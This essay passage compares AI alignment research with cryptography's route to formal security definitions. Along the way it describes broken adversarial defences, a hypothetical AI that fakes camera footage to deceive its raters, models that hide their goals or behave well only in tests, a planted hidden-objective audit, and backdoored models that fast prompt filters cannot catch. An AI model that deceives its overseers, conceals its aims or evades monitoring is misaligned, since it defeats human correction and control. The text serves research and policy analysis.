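This has all the parts of a cryptographic security definition, but designers still failed to meet it. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, counted several hundred papers proposing defences, most of which other researchers quickly broke. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the best-known broken defences: ten methods for detecting altered inputs, then seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, then thirteen more in 2020.

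Nicholas Carlini helped to break all of these. In 2020 he had expected to find better defences, but the thirteen failed in much the same way as the earlier ones, and he saw no new deep lesson in them. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini 2020), he blames incentives. People who have spent six months on a defence have little reason to attack it seriously, because a successful attack would leave them with nothing to publish. Referees also preferred papers that claimed to stop every kind of adversary and tended to reject those with more modest claims. A cryptography referee would instead expect a paper to state an adversary model with limits.

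The attacks improved testing. Ten of the thirteen papers at least included an attack designed for their own defence, which earlier papers often didn't. Researchers also set up public leaderboards that test every defence in the same way. But the field had nothing like a reduction to a simpler assumption.

One kind of defence does come with a proof. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a fraction p of noisy copies, more than half, get that label. No alteration can then change the answer if its total size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is below

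σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives a total size of about 12.2. The guarantee therefore covers alterations only about a tenth as large as the usual definition allows. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues, as its title suggests, that such proofs don't yet make a model secure in practice.

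Carlini (2021) summed up the position in a talk with the slide "We are crypto pre-Shannon". He also borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist David Evans that shows how far apart the standards are.

| Field | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance at which people call the system broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Systems security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 1/2 | 1 |

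Researchers lack even the kind of formal definition for language models that they have for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that "harmful" has no formal meaning, and that there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write, like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes. If a user types out a dangerous text and the model repeats it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing, so this shouldn't count as a win. Cryptographers exclude such trivial wins by rule. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, for example, the attacker may not request decryption of the target ciphertext. A program can easily enforce that rule by comparing ciphertexts, but it can't easily check whether a user already knew something.

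Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs the judge misses. Companies also patch their models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack stopped working because of a general improvement or because the company blocked that one attack.

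In response to the claim that newer models are plainly harder to break, Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little progress against the worst ones. Later results from FAR.AI slightly support the claim, since two models withstood everything the testers tried. But none of this work has produced an agreed definition. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also doubts that outsiders will test language-model defences as thoroughly as they tested image defences, because doing so costs more and pays them little. The contests partly address the problem of money, though the sponsors choose the targets.

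### Christiano's failure stories

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, attacks alignment algorithms before anyone has built them. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes proposing an algorithm and then looking for a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the algorithm.

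He starts with a system that predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plans whose videos they would rate highest. In the failure scenario, the system models the world more accurately than the raters do. It tampers with the cameras to show people fake, pleasant footage that scores higher than any real footage would.

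Christiano's next algorithm gives the raters AI assistants to point out consequences the raters have missed. This fails if the system's knowledge of events off camera came from a search too large to divide among assistants. He then considers allowing only models of the world that a person can understand. In his story of how this could fail, the system simulates the world atom by atom, but he finds that this is impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A less extreme version of the story still works, so he goes back to changing the algorithm.

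Christiano argues that early cryptographers worked similarly, telling stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, until definitions such as Goldwasser and Micali's emerged. Mental poker fits this description well. But Lipton's objection to it was an arithmetical fact that anyone could check, while a failure story depends on what people find plausible. Christiano concedes that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise". He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and he didn't expect a proof of safety even if one were found.

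His third example is the best evidence that the method can do more than compare intuitions, because he refuted his own story by argument. So far it has led to a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, but not to a definition.

### Who or what the adversary is

The contests treat the user as the adversary. Users are fairly easy to describe because they send inputs and read outputs, but developers often leave out the details. The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to state which attackers they considered and what they assumed whenever they make a claim about a safeguard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

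Training can also work against developers, although nobody intends it to. It reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so if the scoring is slightly wrong, it will tend to produce behaviour that exploits the error, much as an attacker would.

The hardest adversary would be the model itself, if it behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Cryptographers protect a scheme by assuming that the adversary's computing power is limited, but if the model is more capable than the people checking it, the defenders are more limited than the adversary. Most cryptographers also believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs are equally long and always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, warns that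 if a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) hid its workings in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the weights change during training. It treats the weights as possibly hostile, because training has optimised them to look good to people, but does not treat data about the outside world this way.

People who worry about different adversaries need different definitions, just as ElGamal encryption is secure against one adversary and insecure against another. Researchers also disagree about whether alignment needs an adversary model at all. In a talk on 28 October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described this uncertainty by imagining two worlds, following Impagliazzo, who imagined five.

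In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable AI systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. A solution has to withstand the worst a system could do, and partial solutions can be dangerous because they make people feel safe.

In Basinland, alignment is hard but nothing is working against it. Training a system is like rolling a ball into one of many valleys, some of which are good. If developers can get the system close to a good valley, automated methods will bring it the rest of the way. Small errors don't ruin the result, and several partial methods can combine into one that works. Basinland isn't safe either, so developers would still have to monitor their systems.

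In Adversaria, researchers would have good reason to copy cryptography's explicit adversaries and worst-case guarantees. But they might not be able to learn from failures in use, as cryptographers did, because people may not get a second chance with a very powerful AI system. In Basinland, a cryptographic definition could be too strict. A good training method might fail it because of a situation that never arises, and researchers could spend years trying to prove something they didn't need. They would do better to measure how wide the good valleys are and work out how to steer training into them.

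Irving regards the two worlds as extremes and doesn't say which is ours. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, leans towards Adversaria. In an interview with Petillo, she agrees with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that trial and error naturally leads to capable systems but not to aligned ones. It is harder to settle which of Irving's worlds we live in than which of Impagliazzo's. Impagliazzo's worlds differ in precise mathematical statements, such as whether one-way functions exist, but Irving admits that the questions meant to separate his own may not yet be precise enough to do so. Developers could also be in Basinland without knowing it, in which case cautious ones would still want worst-case guarantees.

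### Four attempts at a formal language

Goldwasser noticed the missing definition when she became interested in alignment. She wanted to stop models from producing bad information, which requires a definition of "bad". She read on Wikipedia that alignment meant "aligning with human values". "I don't even know what that means," she said in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). Her reason was that human values seem to keep changing.

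In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali had avoided a similar difficulty. They required an encryption scheme to hide every fact about a message, so they didn't have to decide which facts were worth hiding. That works for encryption because the receiver has a key and can still read the message, but an AI model that withheld everything that might be bad would be useless to everyone.

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test. Its rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC illustrates this with the problem of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers checked, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04.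 An estimator of ARC's kind starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that each number's score is unrelated to the others. It changes its estimate only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

ARC calls such estimators "mechanistic". It conjectures that for every type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. For one simple type, ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling. But it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC also hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this hope into a mathematical conjecture. The post describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

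Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University treats alignment as a problem of communication, in two papers for a conference in January 2026. N agents, human or artificial, exchange messages until they probably agree, to within ε, about M objectives. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, even if every agent has unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that aligning a system to all human values is intractable and that developers should pick a small set of values.

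Nayebi himself chooses corrigibility, which means letting people correct the system or switch it off. He ranks five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the assigned task. The system may never sacrifice a higher goal for a lower one. Nayebi proves that the best policy under this ranking is corrigible, and he bounds the chance of failure if the system has learned the goals imperfectly. One reader objected that keeping people alive isn't on the list. Nayebi replied that killing everyone would be irreversible, so the fourth goal rules it out. He defines the goals for an idealised game and leaves open how well developers could train them into a language model.

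Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents in general, including people. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent, which considers every possible program as an explanation of the world and favours the short ones. No computer could run AIXI, and it would be dangerous if one could. Kosoy hopes to replace its assumptions with workable ones and eventually define what it means for an agent to be aligned. Researchers could then prove that an algorithm meets the definition, or at least base its safety on conjectures with strong evidence, "like in cryptography". She has a theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complicated for it to simulate, but is still looking for a set of possible worlds that is rich enough to be realistic and simple enough to learn.

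The UK AI Security Institute is funding many approaches to alignment and has published lists of open problems. One problem in its *Learning Theory* agenda concerns debate, in which AI systems argue to help a weaker judge. Some debate methods come with a proof that the system will be honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a million and the system makes 100 million decisions a day, that still allows 100 dishonest decisions a day, any one of which could be disastrous. The institute asks whether anyone can limit what a system does in those cases. It also asks how much harm an adversary of a given power could cause through a system's mistakes, and it knows of no earlier work on this. Answering this second question would require an adversary model and a measure of harm, and the agenda does not provide either.

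### The objection from deep learning

Critics of this work say that theory can do less for AI than it did for cryptography, because cryptographers can choose mathematics they understand, while developers train neural networks and only then find out what they have learned. Kosoy concedes that there is no good theory of why training large neural networks (deep learning) works. Theorists have proved that learning is infeasible for some kinds of data, including data that a network could represent perfectly. Networks usually succeed on real data anyway, so the world probably has some property that makes learning feasible, but nobody has managed to describe it.

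She replies that theory could still help in three ways. Someone might find a theory of deep learning, or at least well-supported conjectures about it. Researchers might build a different kind of AI that they understand from the start. Or they might prove things about a simple algorithm and design a practical one by analogy, as engineers did when they based deep Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method, on an older method with a mathematical theory. She adds that experiments alone can't show whether a trend will continue, because a more capable system may suddenly behave differently.

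The analogy is the weakest of the three. The proof for Bluetooth failed to protect real devices because it covered a slightly different protocol from the one they used, and a large neural network would differ much more from a simple model of it. A different kind of AI would also have to compete with deep learning, which already works.

Well-supported conjectures are more promising, because cryptographers have long relied on them. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway had no theory of why DES resists attack. Their proof for CBC-MAC assumed that the cipher was hard to distinguish from a random permutation. That assumption was precise enough for other people to attack, and their failed attacks counted as evidence for it. Alignment researchers have no agreed assumption of this kind about trained networks. ARC's conjecture is a step towards one, but it concerns networks with random weights, not the trained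 networks that people want to align.

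## Venues, shared tests, access and demand in alignment research

Researchers can trust a conjecture about neural networks only if others have tried hard to refute it, so it matters how many people work on alignment and where they see each other's results. In his October 2025 talk, Irving estimated that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches.

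### People and money

Another estimate allows a rough check. It counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and finds that the number grows by about 21 per cent a year. If it had always grown at that rate, the total up to 2025 would be

600 × (1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.21² + …) ≈ 3,500 person-years.

This figure is rough. The estimate counts every organisation at its 2025 staff size from its first year onward, which inflates the early numbers. It also includes work that isn't alignment, such as protecting chatbots from misuse, and probably misses some people at the AI companies.

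Even so, alignment has more researchers than cryptography had when its first definitions appeared. CRYPTO '81 had 102 registrants, few of whom worked on definitions. FAR.AI's summary of one meeting, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), reports more than 200 attendees.

Experienced people are scarcer. Irving and others from the UK AI Security Institute founded Resolution, a non-profit, in 2026 with the research group Timaeus. Resolution says a shortage of senior researchers is one of the main obstacles to spending the money now available. It plans to hire 40 to 80 people within two years, but none who still need much mentoring, and it admits that this may leave beginners worse off. In cryptography, Goldwasser and Micali were beginners who took up a great deal of Blum's time.

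Funding has grown quickly. UK AISI's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by the following February. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 42 countries. The institute chose 60 projects. These are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

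The institute's three showcase projects have little in common. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives, and control over what an AI system remembers, could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Each team could meet its own standard and still not give the others a way to tell whether a system is aligned.

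UK AISI promised a second round of its Alignment Project for summer 2026 but now says a similar programme is unlikely that year (*The Alignment Project*). Most of the new money has instead gone to one organisation, Resolution. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving took six weeks to approve a $160 million grant to Resolution, roughly four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Of that grant, $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

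Resolution wants many approaches in one organization because it thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would get few exchanges before then. Cryptography's history gives this some support. Rogaway and Micali talked for hours at a time, while the researchers who studied protocols with formal logic met elsewhere and kept their own standards for nearly twenty years. But the close-knit theorists also all ignored shared-key encryption. Resolution tries to guard against shared blind spots by giving its research directors wide freedom, though they all report to Irving.

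The companies that build AI systems also pay for some of this work. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Rogaway's worry is that sponsors influence which problems researchers choose. It applies here, although it isn't possible to tell from the published list of projects what the sponsors would have refused.

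### Where alignment researchers publish

A cryptographer in the 1980s could present a new definition at STOC and meet engineers at CRYPTO. Alignment papers are scattered across journals, machine learning conferences, workshops, preprint archives, company reports and online forums. The Alignment Journal's *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a new refereed journal, criticises all of these venues. It says that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the subject, while machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in performance and rush their referees. It adds that workshops filter papers poorly, and that only the most popular forum posts get careful expert review. The journal's founders have an interest in making these criticisms, but Koblitz and Menezes made similar complaints about hurried refereeing in cryptography.

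Some venues now have criteria written for alignment. AAAI (2025), the main American association for AI research, created a separate alignment track for its January 2026 conference. Referees judged whether a paper addressed a central problem, engaged with earlier work, offered something new and tested its method well enough. These criteria are sensible, but a paper could meet them all without defining "aligned" or stating its method's assumptions. The track also accepted papers on topics as different as interpretability, regulation and public participation, so a single definition would hardly have suited it.

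The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October, is stricter. A paper's main claim must still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark behind it. The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Editors will reject new benchmarks without review. They will do the same with reports of what someone found inside a model if the reports make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

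This is the nearest thing in alignment to what a cryptography referee expects, but assessing it takes more judgement. By the late 1990s, a cryptography referee could check whether a scheme met a definition that everyone knew, whereas an alignment referee can only ask whether the author's own definition is clear and worth having.

The journal also turns away attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. It accepts counterexamples to claimed guarantees, so Lipton's observation about mental poker would probably have qualified, but many jailbreaks would not. CRYPTO published ciphers, attacks and proofs side by side, which brought people who broke schemes into contact with those who defined security. A theory journal that leaves most attacks to other venues could keep these groups apart. The journal does, however, invite reports of attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason,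 which cryptographers rarely published.

The journal plans to pay referees to get careful reviews, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one draft scale, a referee who delivered an excellent report on a 20-page paper two weeks early and wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses would earn $1,500. A trial at the ODYSSEY conference in 2025 cost about $850 a paper. Referees sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond to authors. Some of the best-informed referees, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, couldn't take the money.

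The same people appear in several of these places. Kosoy is a senior editor of the journal, and Christiano and Irving advise it. Another senior editor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, co-chaired the AAAI track, and a third, Daniel Murfet, helped found Resolution. As with the students of Blum and Even, this overlap could make agreement easier to reach but less convincing to outsiders.

### What courses teach

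MIT's spring 2026 course on cryptography and machine learning comes closest to teaching alignment as cryptographers teach encryption. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) begin *Lecture 18* with altered images and explain why the usual limit on changes to an image is unsatisfactory. Real attackers can put a sticker on a stop sign, which exceeds the limit. Without any limit, an attacker could repaint the stop sign as a yield sign, and no classifier could be expected to call it a stop sign. A satisfactory rule would require the altered object to remain the same kind of object, but nobody has formally defined that.

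Goldwasser and colleagues avoided the problem in 2020 by letting the classifier decline to answer. For a small number δ, they ask for two things:

- On ordinary inputs, the classifier declines with probability at most δ.
- On the adversary's inputs, it either answers correctly or declines, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For example, suppose the true rule labels every number above some cut-off "yes", and the training examples label 2 and 3 "no" and 7 and 9 "yes". Any cut-off between 3 and 7 fits these examples. All of these cut-offs label 8 "yes", so the classifier does too. But a cut-off of 4 labels 5 "yes" and a cut-off of 6 labels it "no", so the classifier declines to label 5. An adversary can pick any number and never get a wrong answer. With enough training examples, the classifier will also rarely decline on ordinary inputs.

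The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among those the classifier considers. That is plausible when the rule is a cut-off, but nobody can list a set of rules for "harmful" that is sure to include the right one.

The lecture then turns to filters that screen prompts before a language model sees them. Its main theorem concerns filters that run much faster than the model. Under a cryptographic assumption, an attacker can construct a source of prompts and a modified model that behaves normally on nearly all ordinary prompts but answers harmful requests hidden in innocent-looking ones. Under the same assumption, no fast filter can reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Gluch and colleagues point out that this doesn't make existing models vulnerable, because the attacker supplies the model as well as the prompts.

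Students of this course therefore learn exact definitions with explicit adversaries. But the lectures use "alignment" to mean stopping a model from giving wrong or dangerous answers. The UK institute's definition also includes keeping AI systems under human oversight, which a prompt filter doesn't address.

Other teaching covers more topics but gives fewer definitions. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) ranges from machine learning and safety engineering to ethics and governance. ARENA, a training programme for research engineers, teaches mostly through coding exercises. Students can learn many problems and methods this way, but Katz and Lindell's readers also learn what their field means by "secure".

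### Benchmarks and thresholds compared with competitions

AI researchers already share many tests, such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. AI companies also publish system cards, reports on how they tested a new model, and many set thresholds in advance for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Benchmarks and company tests both differ from a NIST competition in who controls them and what outsiders can examine.

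| | Standards competition | Public benchmark | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | A standards body, usually after public comment | The researchers who write the tasks | The company |
| Who may attack | Anyone | Anyone who can use the model, though most people only run the fixed tasks | Company staff and outsiders they invite |
| What outsiders can see | The whole design and code | Often the tasks, but not always the model's weights or training | The company's account of the tests |
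| What counts as failure | One sufficiently cheap attack | A low average score | A result that the company judges to be over the line |

The last row matters most for alignment. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 10,000. A benchmark of 1,000 typical conversations would miss this about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.90. In a million conversations a day, the model would do it about 100 times. An attacker in a competition searches for these rare failures and needs to find only one.

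Developers may also train models on public tasks, by accident or on purpose, which can raise the models' scores on those tasks. A published cipher doesn't become more likely to pass a test when its designers learn what the test contains.

Thresholds are more like a security definition in one respect, because the company sets them before it tests the model. But they mostly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than whether the model does what people intend. The company can also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When NIST tried to weaken Keccak after the SHA-3 contest, cryptographers could see exactly what would change, and NIST withdrew the proposal.

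Standards bodies have so far mainly produced guidance on managing risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) lets an auditor certify a company's procedures for managing AI, but not the behavior of its models. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning is more useful for definitions because it sorts attackers by their goals, abilities and knowledge, which can be used to build an adversary model. None of these documents defines mathematically when a system is aligned, so none could serve as the call for a competition.

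A contest would also need a winning condition that the organisers could check, and they can create one by planting the flaw themselves. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Because the organisers knew the objective, everyone could agree on which teams had found it. But a team that finds a planted objective may still miss one that arose by itself.

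### Who can study the strongest models

Three of the four teams in that exercise could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could use the model only through its ordinary interface, did not find it. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that outsiders with ordinary access may miss important facts about a model.

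Most outside researchers have only that kind of access to the leading companies' models, and no access to some of the strongest. Resolution expects some of the most capable models to stay out of general use for long periods. Companies may refuse to share them with groups that lack strong security, and sometimes others may also have a say in who gets access. Resolution gives this as a reason for being large, since one organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Small groups and universities, where cryptography's definitions began, would be at a disadvantage.

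Kerckhoffs's rule works for ciphers because revealing a design does no harm and users can replace a stolen key. But anyone who has an AI model's weights can use the model's abilities and train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy.

Restricting access to models can be justified. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in current cryptography. If the companies had already released the models involved, criminals might have found the same weaknesses before anyone could replace the affected systems.

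That argument covers weights and dangerous results, but not everything companies keep to themselves. A company could publish how it trains a model to be honest, or how its monitoring works, without giving anyone the model's abilities. Designing the monitoring to work even against a model that knew all about it would follow Kerckhoffs's advice. Rivals could still copy the published methods, and attackers could study the monitoring for gaps. Designers of ciphers accepted the risk from attackers because they expected friendly attackers to find most of the gaps first, but friendly attackers may not have that head start with AI systems already in use.

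Researchers can avoid some of the limits on access by studying models whose weights are public. They can examine such a model's internals, retrain it and publish everything, much as cryptanalysts study weakened versions of AES. A definition that works for these models might also work for stronger ones, but researchers can learn little about a model that recognises tests by studying one that can't.

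Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would solve the access problem. It chose to be independent partly so that it could speak out forcefully if alignment turned out to be very hard, and partly because it thinks safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches.

### Auditors without criteria

Until recently, demand for alignment came mainly from customers, who want models that follow instructions. Customers notice frequent failures, but they can't easily check for rare or concealed ones. Governments have begun to ask for such checks.

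In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that set no dates. On 3 December they agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
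| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that somebody else wrote, but here the standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different one.

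*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the controls should "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could, for example, check whether a company logs what its models connect to and investigates unexpected connections. But the statement doesn't specify whose expectations count, how hard the auditor should try to provoke a failure, or how rare a failure has to be.

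Auditors would also like a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal of its own. UK AISI asks in its *Learning Theory* agenda whether anyone can define one, and says it knows of no earlier work on the question. Nobody is likely to answer it by the end of January, so the companies will probably write standards about procedures instead, such as who reviews a test and who can stop a release.

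Such standards could still help. Bellare and Rogaway found two of their best problems because IBM's engineers needed something that worked but couldn't define it exactly. Auditors who have to sign a report may find similar gaps, and could tell researchers about them if their contracts allow it. But Bellare and Rogaway took years over their definitions and corrected them in public, while a company with 59 days will be tempted to choose whatever it can already measure.

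Early standards can also last a long time. Critics called the DES key too short before the cipher became a standard in 1977, and the US government didn't adopt a successor until 2001. Those critics could base their calculations on the key's length, 56 bits. Inoue and Minematsu could show that OCB2 failed its definition nine years after ISO had adopted it. But outsiders can't check a rule against "unexpected" access in this way until the company publishes what it expects its models to do.

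## How long agreement took and how long alignment might take

The six companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt their standards. Cryptographers took six years to get from the idea of public-key encryption to a definition of secure encryption, and most of their other steps toward agreement took longer.

### Cryptography's intervals

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's perfect secrecy, 1949 | Goldwasser and Micali's definition, 1982 | 33 |
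| The idea of public-key encryption, 1976 | Goldwasser and Micali's definition, 1982 | 6 |
| Goldwasser and Micali's definition, 1982 | A definition of authenticated encryption, 2000 | 18 |
| A definition of key exchange, 1993 | Other researchers widely understand it | About 10 |
| A definition of authenticated encryption, 2000 | TLS 1.3 requires it, 2018 | 18 |

How long agreement took depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. The first definition took six years if the count starts in 1976, but twelve if it starts with James Ellis's secret paper at GCHQ in 1970. A count that ends when ordinary web traffic benefited might run from 1976 to TLS 1.3, which is 42 years.

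The delays also had different causes. Between 1976 and 1982 nobody had the definition. For much of the time between 1982 and 2000, theorists had the tools to define authenticated encryption but hadn't noticed the problem. Rogaway told Con Diaz that most of his own work was of this kind and could have been done years earlier. After 1993 the definition of key exchange was in print, but few people had understood it. The ten-year figure is Rogaway's estimate, made from memory three decades later. After 2000 many engineers knew about authenticated encryption but kept using older methods.

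If alignment in 2026 is where cryptography was in 1976, the same intervals would put the first lasting definition in 2032, the counterpart of authenticated encryption in 2050, and its compulsory use in a major protocol in 2068. The first definition would come in 2059 if 2026 is more like 1949, and in 2027 if it is more like 1981. People recognise a starting point only afterwards, so nobody can tell which year is the right match, or whether someone has already written the definition.

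Calendar years are a poor unit for comparing the two fields because they ignore how many people were working. If all 102 people on the CRYPTO '81 list had worked full-time on cryptography since 1976, they would have put in about 600 person-years by 1982. Irving estimates that alignment research has already taken a few thousand, and the field still has no agreed definition. Alignment may be a harder problem, or its researchers may have devoted most of their effort to things other than definitions.

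The table also leaves out waits that haven't ended, such as Rogaway's wait for a satisfactory definition of joint computation on secret inputs, so an average of the completed waits would underestimate how long agreement takes.

Differential privacy is a more encouraging case if we count from Dinur and Nissim's attack, since the definition followed only three years later. But it came 29 years after Dalenius stated the goal.

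### Dai and Christiano on the comparison

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, disagreed about this history in the comments under Christiano's *My research methodology*. Christiano had compared his failure stories to the informal reasoning of early cryptographers. Dai said the comparison made him much more pessimistic about alignment and asked why it didn't do the same for Christiano.

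Dai points out that cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into something as exact as indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack, and then to find schemes that achieve it. By then, people had already deployed the earliest public-key schemes, and attackers had broken them. In most of computer science, researchers can define a concept, prove theorems about it and run the algorithm to see what happens. Dai expects each of these steps to be many times harder in alignment. He also worries that a nearly correct idea could be worse than none, because it might make people feel safe enough to build systems they would otherwise have held off on.

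It is about right to say that cryptography took decades, if that includes the time taken to prove schemes secure as well as to agree on definitions. The definition of chosen-ciphertext security came about fifteen years after 1976, and the OAEP encryption scheme did not have a correct security proof until about ten years after that.

Christiano replied that he wasn't sure why he was less pessimistic. Dai had cited practical systems that failed despite security analysis, but Christiano doubted that anyone had expected the proofs to cover every attack. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a model leaves out, and the gaps remain because nobody prioritizes them. As a layperson who knows some theory, he thought he could find such gaps in almost any system with a claimed proof.

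He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. There were four possibilities: its security proof had no important gap, people already knew of one, an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort, or an expert could find one with a lot of effort. Christiano guessed that people already knew of an important gap.

Christiano had a deeper doubt about the analogy. Cryptographers defend a system against attackers who already exist, while alignment researchers are mostly trying to avoid creating an attacker, and he didn't know whether their efforts would turn out the same way.

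Dai also asked what Christiano would do if proofs of alignment were infeasible. Christiano said he would prove whatever key properties he could and work out how a system might fail if his assumptions were wrong. He would also make the most harmful-seeming changes to training that still satisfied the argument for safety, and test the results.

The later history of cryptography gives each of them some support. Timing attacks fit Christiano's account, since theorists knew that their proofs ignored time. OCB2 does not fit it, because its proof failed within its own model and nobody noticed for fourteen years. Christiano had said that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where people's analyses were wrong in subtle and surprising ways, and OCB2 is one such case.

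### Dai's warning about metaethics

In November 2025 Dai extended the comparison to philosophy in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*. As an intern at a large software company, he had to attack a pseudorandom generator that another employee had invented for a product. He had no experience with this kind of attack but quickly found one, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers see this so often that they tell people not to "roll your own crypto", meaning not to rely on a home-made scheme that others haven't thoroughly examined.

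Metaethics is the study of what values and morality are. Dai thinks many alignment plans assume an answer without stating it. If objective moral truths exist, aligning AI systems with human values may be pointless, and developers should instead build systems that can discover those truths. Building such a system could be disastrous if those truths don't exist.

But nobody can refute a metaethical theory as conclusively as Dai broke the generator. A critic can usually show only that the theory has a strange implication, and a determined defender will accept the implication. Metaethics also has no well-tested theory to use instead, whereas a programmer can always use AES.

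One reader asked what people should do instead. Dai suggested looking for alignment methods that would turn out acceptably under every metaethical position people now hold. If that proves too hard, he said, researchers should tell company leaders, officials and the public. He also suggested supporting a pause in AI development. Another reader objected that the warning suits software engineers but not researchers, who have to invent new things. Dai pointed to his footnote, which says that people may invent whatever they like but shouldn't deploy it before extensive review and consensus.

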